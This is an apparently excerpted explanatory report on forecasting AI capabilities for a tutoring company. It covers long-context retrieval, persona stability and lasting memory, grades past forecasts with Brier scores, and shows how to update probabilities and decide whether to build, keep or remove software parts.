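Trends in related abilities help set the range for the pace of improvement. On eight-needle retrieval near 1 million tokens, the best reported error rate fell from 83.6% in June 2025 to 3.7% in September 2026, halving about every 3.3 months. Personas probably can't improve much faster than that, because laboratories were competing on that test and none are competing to keep Ada in character. Progress could be slower if providers strengthen their models' default character, which would make Ada's rules harder to maintain. The company therefore considers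 halving times of 4, 8 and 24 months.

No one has measured how often current models would break character in this test. A model that did so once in 200 turns would fail about 10% of lessons, so the company tries starting failure rates above and below 10%. The table shows how many months it would take for the failure rate to reach 1%.

| Share of lessons with a break today | Halves every 4 months | Halves every 8 months | Halves every 24 months |
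|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5% | 9 | 19 | 56 |
| 20% | 17 | 35 | 104 |

Six of the nine combinations reach the target within 25 months. If all nine are equally likely, the probability of reaching it in that time is 67%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass a single test only about 65% of the time, though several models will get a chance before the deadline. The company therefore lowers its estimate to 60%.

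The possible dates run from spring 2027 to the middle of 2035, and the range would be wider if the failure rate might not fall at all. Different starting assumptions could justify a forecast of anything from about 30% to 80%. The table mainly shows that the most helpful measurement would be the current failure rate. A pilot of 100 lessons on a current model would cost little and would give a rough idea of which row applies. If the tutor broke character in 20 of them, only one of the three halving times would bring the rate down quickly enough, whereas all three would if it broke character in two.

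### The chance of having all three

The company now has a 60% probability of YES for each of its first three questions. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that all three resolve YES would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If all three always resolved the same way, the chance would be 60%. That is the maximum, because a combination of outcomes can't be more likely than its least likely part.

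The three outcomes are probably partly correlated, because general progress helps with all three abilities and so would a fall in the price of running models. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each ability has a 90% chance of arriving in time if it is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each ability then has a 60% chance overall. The chance that all three arrive in time is 73% if progress is fast and 3% if it is slow, which averages to 38%.

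Abilities can also conflict. A provider might strengthen the default character in a way that weakens Ada, or release a model that retrieves less accurately than its predecessor, as Anthropic apparently did with Opus 4.7. Strong conflicts could push the joint chance below 22%. The questions allow a different model to pass each test, and the chance would also be lower if one model had to pass all three.

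None of these figures applies to the company's fourth question, which still needs its own estimate.

Requiring all three abilities makes the forecast date later, just as it lowers the probability. If each ability has a constant hazard rate that gives it a 60% chance of arriving within two years, its median arrival is about 1.5 years away, in mid-2028. If the three are independent, the median arrival of the last one is 3.4 years away, in spring 2030. The company could reasonably plan to drop any one part in 2028 and still budget for maintaining at least one of them two years later.

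## How past forecasts have fared

The company's estimate for lasting memory depends heavily on what a few well-known people in AI expect. Most of their forecasts aren't due yet. But other people have made predictions about context length, memory and agents since 2023, and some of those have come due or will by the end of 2026.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

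score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers every question with 50% scores 0.25 each time.

Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. One who exaggerates to 95% can expect a worse score of 0.18.

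A single score shows very little about skill. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) gives a confidence level for each prediction, from 55% to 90%. If those levels were exactly right, the 17 scores would average about 0.18, but some would be close to zero and others probably above 0.5. A score of 0.04 on one prediction could therefore come from good judgement or from luck.

### Forecasts of context length

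In *The Context Length Observation*, Rickard expected the maximum context length of leading models to double about every two years, much as Moore's Law describes for the number of transistors on a chip. His post is undated, but it mentions GPT-4's 128,000-token window, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023.

Rickard's own figures show much faster growth than his rule implies. OpenAI's windows grew from 512 tokens in 2018 to 128,000 in 2023, doubling about every seven and a half months. His rule would take 128,000 tokens in November 2023 to only about 370,000 by December 2026, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra accepts 1.05 million. In the same post he wrote that length had doubled every year on average. That rate would have given almost 1.1 million, which is close partly by luck, since OpenAI's window shrank and recovered along the way.

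The result also depends on the starting point. In May 2024, Google (2024) announced a 2-million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Doubling that every two years gives 4.8 million tokens by December 2026, nearly five times what Gemini 4 accepts. From a starting point six months earlier, the same rule gives an estimate that is too low.

One of Rickard's reasons was also mistaken. He believed FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, had made the computation grow only in proportion to text length. It did that for memory use, but not for the number of comparisons.

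Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a vaguer forecast in a talk at Stanford. According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, he expected "very large context windows" within the next year, along with agents and software that turns text into actions. Mi3 reported that he said models could take a million-word prompt and were on their way to 10 million. A video of the talk appeared by August 13, 2024, the date in Recall's *Stanford ECON295/CS323 I 2024 I The Age of AI, Eric Schmidt* (2024).

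If "very large" meant 1 million tokens, Gemini had already met Schmidt's forecast. If it meant 10 million, Llama 4 Scout advertised that much in April 2025, though its early hosts offered only a small part of it. The deadline is also vague, because the interviewer had asked about the next year or two, according to a transcript on Hugging Face. On any of these readings, the context windows available to users grew much less than Schmidt's talk suggested.

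Sixteen days after that date, the start-up Magic announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a context window of 100 million tokens. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) describes HashHop, a test in which the model reads pairs of random character strings and has to follow a chain from one string to the next. Random strings give no clues from meaning, so the test avoids a weakness of hidden-sentence tests. When the model wrote out each step, it scored 100% up to 32 million tokens and between 85% and 95% at 100 million.

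But Magic had trained that model on such strings, so the scores don't show that it could read 100 million tokens of ordinary text or code. Magic said its separate prototype for writing code was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. It was also training a larger model but gave no release date. LLM Reference's *Magic*, last verified on December 1, 2026, still lists LTM-2-mini as the company's latest model and describes it as a research prototype that Magic never released to the public.

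The claim about LTM-2-mini's context window has nevertheless lasted. LLM Reference's *Best Long Context LLMs (2026)* ranks the model first by "measured" context window. The list's rules require each model to have at least one active provider, but no customer can use LTM-2-mini.

In December 2025, Kai Williams made the clearest forecast in the Understanding AI list, giving an 80% chance that frontier models' context windows would stay around 1 million tokens in 2026. He argued that larger windows run into limits of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and that smaller windows were cheaper and just as effective for most tasks. He allowed that some coding models might have longer windows.

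With a few weeks left, the forecast looks correct. The context windows of the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all about that size. xAI and a few start-ups have offered longer ones during the year, so the result could be disputed if their models count as frontier models. If the forecast holds, Williams scores 0.04. Someone who expected Epoch AI's trend of 30-fold annual growth to continue might have given the same statement a 10% chance and would score 0.81.

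Williams was right about the 1-million-token ceiling, but several companies reached it during the year. When Williams wrote, Anthropic's default window was still 200,000 tokens, and the company was testing 1 million with two models. By March 2026, Willison recorded, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 offered the full million at the standard price.

### Better use before greater length

Nikolay Savinov, a Google DeepMind researcher, discussed the future of long context in an interview announced in Google's *Listen to a podcast deep dive on long context in Gemini models* (2025). In Google's *Deep Dive into Long Context*, the chapter on the future is titled "near-perfect recall and cost reduction", and an earlier chapter covers context windows beyond 2 million tokens.

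Both improvements named in the heading have largely happened. The best retrieval score near 1 million tokens is now almost perfect, and long prompts cost less. Length came last, since the flagship windows didn't grow beyond 2 million tokens. If the heading also gives the order Savinov expected, he was only roughly right about the first two, because quality and price improved together. Anthropic dropped its surcharge months before any model came close to perfect recall. The heading has no dates, so it can't be given a Brier score.

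### Forecasts of memory

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, was much more definite about memory. In the October 2024 transcript of Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?*, he says, "I'm really confident 2025 memory is done, permanent memory."

Retellings changed Suleyman's claim. Marketing AI Institute's *Microsoft AI CEO* gives the date as "by 2025", which could mean a year earlier. News Minimalist's *Microsoft AI CEO unveils plans for near-infinite memory technology by 2025* summarises a Times of India report about prototypes with "near-infinite memory". Prototypes are a much weaker target than finished, permanent memory, and "near-infinite" has no clear threshold. The transcript is the version to grade because it has Suleyman's own words.

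He described software that would search a person's documents, email and calendar much as Microsoft's Copilot already searched the web. That is a memory service run by the provider, the fourth rung on the tutoring company's ladder. He was partly right by that standard. In January 2026, Transformer described Claude storing information about its users in a separate database and looking it up when needed.

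"Done" is a higher standard. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called memory "still very crude, very early", The Independent reported. He was comparing it with an assistant that could remember every word of a person's life, and he had future products to promote. Still, it is hard to count a feature as finished when the head of a leading laboratory calls it crude. Suleyman's forecast was therefore wrong as worded, though partly right in substance.

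Suleyman also expected memory to arrive well before AI that takes actions, but that order looks wrong. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people nearly five hours, according to a METR estimate in Understanding AI.

The same estimate can be used to check a forecast by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. In Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, recorded in 2025, he said that at some point between the end of that year and a year after the recording, software agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, "or a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work". The second alternative came true on time if a 50% success rate counts as competent. The forecast was easier to satisfy because either alternative was enough.

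Douglas's forecast about learning is harder to judge. Transformer quotes him as predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* traces the remark to the podcast No Priors, which lists him among the guests who gave predictions for that year.

Whether Douglas's forecast has come true depends on what counts as a solution. Current products such as Claude Managed Agents and Codex rely on notes, which help a model continue its work but don't change its weights. Patel has argued, probably in the episode that StationLM dates to August 7, 2026, that models can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass text files from one session to the next. He compares this to learning the saxophone. By his standard, the forecast was still unfulfilled in August. Someone who accepts notes as a solution might consider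 it fulfilled already. If a solution requires learning through changed weights, the interim grade is no, with less than a month left, because published methods remain mostly small-scale.

### Simple and strong scaffolds

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate forecasts for agents with simple and strong scaffolds. They first fitted a straight line to predict a leading model's Elo rating from its release date. (Elo here comes from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.) They then fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

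score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b))

The constants a and b come from the data, and the curve keeps predictions between 0 and 1. When the method was fitted to older models and used to predict newer ones across six ordinary benchmarks, its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so that error is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts made a year ahead would be.

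The simple scaffold gave a model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. It allowed at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and deleted the oldest messages if the context window overflowed. The strong-scaffold forecasts also used the best results on public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, strong scaffold | Simple scaffold reaches 90% | Strong scaffold reaches 90% |
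|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

They also forecast that the score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, would reach 0.73 in January 2026 and the expert baseline of 1 around December 2026. The 95% interval for the second date runs from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would fit it.

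On SWE-Bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, a gap of 29 points. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of 33 points for January 2026, so they did not expect better models to close it within a year. On Cybench they forecast a gap of only 11 points, which they attribute to other teams having put far less effort into scaffolds for it.

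Grading the strong forecasts requires the best leaderboard scores from January 2026. Grading the simple ones requires running that month's leading models in the original scaffold, because a score from a company's launch announcement may come from different software. Both sets of scores are needed to check the gap that the forecasts imply. Even then, the gap would reflect both the scaffolding and the extra computing power that many leaderboard entries use.

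### The grades

| Who and when | Claim | Stated probability | By the letter | In substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickard, undated | Maximum context length doubles about every two years | None | Too slow from November 2023 | Too slow at first, then too fast |
| Schmidt, 2024 | "Very large context windows" within a year | None | Yes, on a weak reading | Mostly no |
| Magic, August 2024 | A trained model can use 100 million tokens | None | Supported only by Magic's own tests | No public product by December 2026 |
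| Suleyman, October 2024 | Permanent memory is "done" in 2025 | "Really confident" | No | Partly |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Simple scaffold reaches 54% on SWE-Bench Verified and 55% on Cybench in January 2026 | None for these scores | Ungraded | Ungraded |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Strong scaffold reaches 87% and 66% | None for these scores | Ungraded | Ungraded |
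| Savinov, May 2025 | Near-perfect recall and lower cost | None | No deadline | Largely yes |
| Douglas, 2025 | Agents do a couple of hours of competent work by mid-2026 | None | Yes | Yes, for software |
| Douglas, for 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | None | Too vague | Not so far, in the strict sense |
| Williams, December 2025 | Frontier windows stay around 1 million tokens in 2026 | 80% | Yes, so far | Yes, so far |

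Only Williams's forecast can be given a Brier score. If Suleyman's "really confident" were read as 90%, his score would be 0.81 if the forecast failed and 0.01 if it succeeded, so it would depend almost entirely on the meaning of "done". Other statements can't be shown wrong in any particular year because they gave no date. Google called infinite context its "ultimate goal" in 2024, and Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems.

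The table has no row for persona stability, and none of the 17 predictions in Understanding AI concerns it. Suleyman came fairly close to a forecast of it in his Masters of Scale interview, where he said that training a model on tens of thousands of examples would make it follow a chosen behaviour much more stably. But he gave no date or failure rate, and he was describing a custom-trained model, which the company's third question excludes.

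### How quotations distort the record

Bold forecasts are easier to remember and repeat than cautious ones. Suppose 100 people make one forecast each. Twenty of the forecasts are bold, and four of those come true. The other 80 are cautious, and 72 of those come true, so 76% of all the forecasts are correct. If journalists quote each bold forecast ten times as often as each cautious one, only 40% of the quotations will be of forecasts that came true.

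Forecasts also can't be graded if nobody records them. During the 2025 interview, Patel told Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken that he wished they had recorded their predictions the year before. gu-log reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also named 2026 as the year of continual learning, but the table omits that forecast because gu-log doesn't identify the researchers.

Deadlines create a less obvious bias, because until an ability arrives, every expired forecast of its arrival looks optimistic, even if the forecasters as a group were well judged. If ten people each predict a different year from 2025 to 2034 for the arrival of lasting memory, and it arrives in 2030, then only the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have expired by the end of 2026. Both were too early, and no forecast can be shown to be too late until lasting memory arrives.

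Many of the speakers also had something to gain. Suleyman was promoting Copilot, and Douglas works for a company that sells AI models. Magic announced its 100-million-token model alongside $320 million of new investment. Schmidt was one of the investors, and his talk about very large context windows had become public about two weeks earlier. His forecast and Magic's claim therefore shouldn't count as two independent signs that such windows were coming.

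Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can still be right, as Douglas was about software agents, but statements against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Savinov, who worked on Gemini's long context, advised sending a model only the text relevant to the task, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind expert says trimming documents improves accuracy despite large context windows*. He reasoned that the more attention a model gives to one part of a long input, the less it has for the rest.

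### Does the record show a pattern?

These results may form a pattern in which forecasters first underestimated context length and then overestimated it, models learned to use long inputs late but quickly, and people announced memory too early. The evidence differs considerably between these parts.

Context length at first grew faster than Rickard's rule allowed. The Long Context compares GPT-3's window of just over 2,000 tokens, still typical around 2022, with Gemini's 2 million two years later. That thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, while the rule allows one in that time. But Rickard is the only person in the table who underestimated length. People sometimes recall sceptics from around 2021 who thought models might never overcome short contexts, but those memories can't count as forecasts without names and dates.

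The evidence that later forecasts overestimated growth is stronger. Schmidt and Magic both pointed towards context windows far longer than those of 2026's flagship models. Epoch AI's trend and the Metaculus forecasts for 5 million tokens also overestimated growth. But by December 2025 Williams had pointed out that growth had stalled, probably because he looked at the previous 18 months instead of the whole period since 2022.

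Test scores show that models' use of long inputs improved late and rapidly, at least for retrieval. The evidence about how well forecasters anticipated this is weaker, because only Savinov's interview addressed it, and it gave no dates. Extrapolating from Google's scores alone would also have missed the improvement, because they stalled while Anthropic's jumped.

The claim that people predict memory too early has the weakest support. It depends on two forecasts, and Suleyman's was nearly on time if a provider's database of facts counts as memory. The bias from deadlines would also make forecasters seem too early even if they had no such tendency.

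Past forecasts give the tutoring company reason to be careful with announcements of long context windows, because the difference between claimed and usable length is well documented. They give much less reason to lower the 60% probability on the main memory question, which counts notes and provider services as memory. Douglas's agreement with Amodei is also little reason to give more weight to the fast view of memory, since both work at Anthropic and may be relying on the same unpublished results.

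## Revising the forecast and acting on it

The old forecasts that were hardest to grade lacked a date, a probability or an agreed meaning. The tutoring company's questions have all three, but its forecasts are based on what it knew in December 2026 and will become outdated, as the Metaculus medians did. The company needs a routine for updating them and a way to use them in decisions about its software.

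### Keeping a log

Each entry in the company's log records the question's exact wording, the probability, the reasons for it, the results that would change it and the date of the next review. For example, the entry for the twin memory question, which doesn't count notes as memory, might give a probability of 20%. That combines a 40% chance of technical success with a 50% chance that a product follows if it succeeds. The company would raise the forecast if a released model learned a skill across sessions without losing others, and lower it if none had done so by December 2027. It doesn't edit old entries, but records each change in a new one with the date and reasons.

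The company has to name those results beforehand because afterwards people can explain almost any result without changing their forecast. People can also be wrong about what they currently think. In the comments on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one forecaster placed himself between two others. He then checked his own numbers, found that he was close to one of the two, and remarked that his views weren't very stable.

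Saved predictions also help to locate a mistake. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a mistaken assumption about time horizons. The author had expected models to manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check with few resources, but the real factor seemed to be about 20. The author could trace the error to that one assumption because an earlier post contained the predictions.

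The company reviews everything once a quarter. Reviewing after every major release as well would be too much work. One November issue of Zvi's newsletter, *AI #195*, listed five new models from three companies: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. A release should trigger an early review only if it accepts 1.5 million tokens, brings the cost of reading a full history under $2 a lesson, adds a new way of keeping memories, or is a model the company plans to use.

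### New data, new measures and broken methods

Most reviews will involve a new score on a test the company already follows. If the score is within the range the company expected, the company adds it to the series, recalculates and changes the probability by a few percentage points at most.

Changing the measure needs more care, because it can move a forecast even when no model has changed. If laboratories replaced eight-needle retrieval with a harder test, the best published score might fall from 96% to 60%. The company should run at least one model on both tests and record the shift caused by the new test separately from any caused by progress.

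In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for such a change. He compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Data from real work are closer to what most customers want to know. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, and four months is a short period. A forecaster who switched to the new data would be right to show both results for a while.

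One result outside its 90% range is weak evidence against the forecasting method. If the company checks three abilities four times a year and its ranges are accurate, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 12 results will fall outside its range. Several misses in the same direction, or one result that had almost no chance under the method, are better reasons to look for a faulty assumption. The company should use wider ranges until it finds that assumption.

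### How one group revised its forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, published three forecast revisions in 2026 that differ in these ways. The revisions cover the automation of AI research, not memory or personas, but the group explains them in unusual detail.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had added three new models to their data and adopted a new version of METR's test. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how often time horizons double, from every 5.5 months to every 4.

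Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought this milestone required, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of his revision came from this change. Lowering the requirement may have been the right decision, but readers can see that he did it only because the group listed its reasons.

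*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two measures, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the milestone at an uplift of 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

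All three measures gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. It also found that they had been forecasting slightly different things, because some had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. They now all forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically possible. The company's questions are about what customers can buy, so a deliberate slowdown would make a YES less likely.

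The third revision came in November, after METR estimated that research progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They suggested several possible faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

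Other forecasters disagreed about how large the revision should be. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with its direction but thinks people should have made much of the change months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace. A forecaster who expects the next review to raise a probability should raise it now. The group's three revisions in 2026 all moved towards earlier dates, which fits Zvi's complaint, though three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

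Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people revised their forecasts too far. He argues that METR's report is evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but not that the resulting systems would soon surpass experts in every other field. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. By his calculation, if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, their answers implied that AI made them about 1.3 times faster.

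Tadepalli's first point applies even more strongly to the tutoring company, because faster research at one laboratory is weak evidence about whether a model will learn across sessions. But the forecasts behind the company's 40% all predate METR's report, so it should at least calculate how much its forecast could change. If memory research everywhere became 1.7 times as fast, the median of the fast view would fall from 1.5 years to 0.9, and that of the slow view from 6 years to 3.5. The chance of success within two years would rise from 40% to 56%. If the company gives that speedup a 25% chance, its forecast rises to 44%. The uncertainty in its inputs is larger than this four-point change, so it can leave the forecast at 40% and record the argument in the log.

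### Updating the memory forecast

Suppose that in December 2027 there is still no lasting memory in the strict sense. The fast view gave a 63% chance of a year without it, and the slow view gave 89%. The company started with equal weights, so the new weight on the fast view is

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.89) = 41%

The chance for the next two years is still 60% under the fast view and 21% under the other. Weighting these 41 to 59 gives 37%, down from 40%, so a quiet year is only weak evidence against the fast view.

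The company's deadline doesn't move, though. In December 2027 only about a year remains, with a 22% chance of success in that time. Halving that to allow for turning a technical success into a product gives 11% for the twin question, down from 20%. Most of that drop comes from lost time rather than from anything the company has learned.

Over 12 months, the median date moves about 17 months later, from September 2029 to early 2031. The forecast also becomes less precise, since the middle half of the probability spans 6.6 years instead of 5.7. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project notes the same effect in its own forecasts. New data should narrow forecasts on average, but the uncertainty spreads over more years when an event looks further off.

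Now suppose that during 2027 a company releases a model that learns one narrow skill over several sessions, still has it a month later and does no worse on a fixed set of other skills. This falls short of lasting memory in general, but it is more likely if the fast view is right. The company compares the two views with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the signal under the fast view / chance under the slow view

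It had put these chances at 45% and 15%, so the ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises the weight from 41% (odds of 0.71 to 1) to 68% (odds of 2.12 to 1). The chance of success within the next two years rises from 37% to 48%.

The company named the signal in advance, so it must also lower its forecast if the signal doesn't come. The chance of no signal is 55% under the fast view and 85% under the slow one, a ratio of 0.65. Without the signal, the weight on the fast view would fall to 31% and the two-year chance to 33%. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reasoned similarly about METR's time horizons. He had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before but included no such jump, and he took that into account when he revised his timeline.

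| Situation in December 2027 | Weight on the fast view | Chance in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory, signal ignored | 41% | 37% |
| No lasting memory and no signal | 31% | 33% |
| Signal announced but unverified | 55% | 43% |
| Signal confirmed | 68% | 48% |

The unverified row includes a 20% chance that some company will announce such a model even if none exists. An announcement then has a 56% chance under the fast view and a 32% chance under the slow one, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.75. Secrecy can create the same problem even when outsiders do the measuring. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it was proprietary. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about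 data they can't see.

Even if the company put all its weight on the fast view, this model would also give only a 60% chance within two years. If a demonstration convinced the company that a product was months away, it would have to shorten the medians as well as change the weights, and record that its old method had failed.

### Which signals deserve attention

The company can use the same arithmetic to judge which news matters when deciding whether to remove a part. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that it can remove the retriever from its current tutor without making lessons much worse. For each piece of news, it asks how likely that news would be if the retriever were unnecessary, and how likely it would be if the tutor still needed it.

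| Signal | Chance if unnecessary | Chance if still needed | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider advertises a longer window | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| The model gets a near-perfect retrieval score | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| The tutor passes a removal test | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| It passes again on fresh lessons | 64% | 0.25% | 256 | 98% |

The first two rows are judgements. The third uses the error rates the company chose when it designed its removal test. The last row assumes that the two tests share no flaw that could make both results misleading. If the simulated pupils never ask about old lessons, a tutor without a retriever will pass both tests for that reason, and the second pass adds almost no evidence.

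A signal can also matter a lot for one question and hardly at all for another. A window of 2 million tokens from a leading laboratory would remove an obstacle to a YES on the long-context question, but it would not be evidence about memory or personas. Even a convincing removal test applies only to the part, model and lessons that the company tested.

### When a new version scores lower

A drop in performance like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 should usually change the company's plans more than its forecasts, because one passing model is enough for a question to resolve YES. The forecast should fall only if the better model is withdrawn before anyone tests it, or if the drop suggests that providers are giving up the ability for something they value more.

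If the company has already deleted a part, it should first repeat the removal test on both versions with the same settings. If the drop is real, the company can stay on the older version for a time or put the part back.

Published scores won't always show such a fall. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than before but in many ways less useful, and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression and doesn't concern tutoring, but it is still a good reason for the company to test each new model on its own lessons before upgrading.

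### Build now or wait

A part that costs $60,000 to build and brings in $8,000 a month after running costs has to last

60,000 / 8,000 = 7.5 months

to pay for itself. The life that matters is the average. With a constant hazard rate the average is 1.44 times the median, because a few parts last a very long time. An average of 7.5 months corresponds to a median of only 5.2, so the part can be worth building even if it will probably be useless within seven months.

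Suppose the company were starting again with none of its three parts. The costs and benefits below are invented, but the parts' lifespans come partly from the company's forecasts.

| Part | Cost to build | Net benefit a month | Must last | Expected life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | $60,000 | $8,000 | 7.5 months | 20 months | gains about $100,000 |
| Profile store | $30,000 | $2,500 | 12 months | 6 months | loses about $15,000 |
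| Persona routine | $3,000 | $500 | 6 months | 20 months | gains about $7,000 |

The 20-month figure for the retriever comes from the 60% chance that a model can replace it within two years. At a constant hazard rate, that gives an average wait of about 26 months. The company expects to rewrite its software within three years anyway, so it counts at most three years of benefit, which lowers the average to 20 months.

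The retriever may well last longer, because it could still pay for itself after a model can work without it. A model can pass the long-context question at $2 a lesson, while the tutor with its retriever costs $0.60. With 340 pupils and about 5,700 lessons a month, the difference is roughly $8,000 a month before upkeep.

The profile store has a short life because two developments could replace it. A model might keep good enough notes in a plain folder, or a provider's memory service might improve enough to do the job. If the average waits are 26 months and 8 months and the two are independent, their hazard rates add up:

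1 / (1/26 + 1/8) = about 6 months

The company would do better to start with a folder or a rented service, even though lasting memory in the strict sense may be years away.

The persona forecast is the least certain of the three, but that hardly affects the decision. If a model passed the persona test in April 2027, near the earliest date in the company's range, the company would have lost only $1,000 on a routine that started work now. Better forecasting is worth the effort when a mistake would be expensive, so the company should focus on forecasting the two larger parts.

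The company could also wait three months for the next models before building the retriever. If it still needs the retriever then, waiting costs $24,000 in lost benefit. If a model replaces the retriever during those months, waiting saves about $48,000, which is the building cost minus an average of six weeks' benefit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of replacement within three months is above one in three. The company forecasts a chance of about 11%, so it should build now.

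### Making parts easy to remove

A part of a system that is no longer needed can still make its results worse. leehanchung recounts how the developer Lance Martin built a research assistant in 2024 that gave each section of a report to a separate worker, because models couldn't yet use tools reliably. By 2025 they could, but his new version still had several agents writing sections at once, and the sections didn't fit together. The reports improved when he moved all the writing into one final step.

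The company can make each part easier to remove by putting it behind a switch, storing its data as plain text and writing down which weakness of the model it makes up for. Suppose this adds $4,000 to the cost of a part but cuts the cost of removal from $15,000 to $2,000. It also makes tests easier to run, so the company notices six months sooner that it can stop paying $1,500 a month for upkeep. If the part is removed, the total saving is $22,000, so the extra design work is worthwhile when the chance of ever removing the part is above 18%. For the retriever, that chance is about 75% within three years.

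When deciding whether to keep a part, the company should ignore what it spent building it. It should delete the part if keeping it costs more than it brings in and the tutor has passed the removal test twice without it. For example, if the cost of reading a full history fell to $0.90 a lesson, the retriever would save only about $1,700 a month, less than an upkeep bill of $2,000.

It should first switch off a part for a tenth of its pupils, and not in the weeks before an exam. The code and the pupils' data should stay in storage until the tutor has gone through at least one model upgrade without them.
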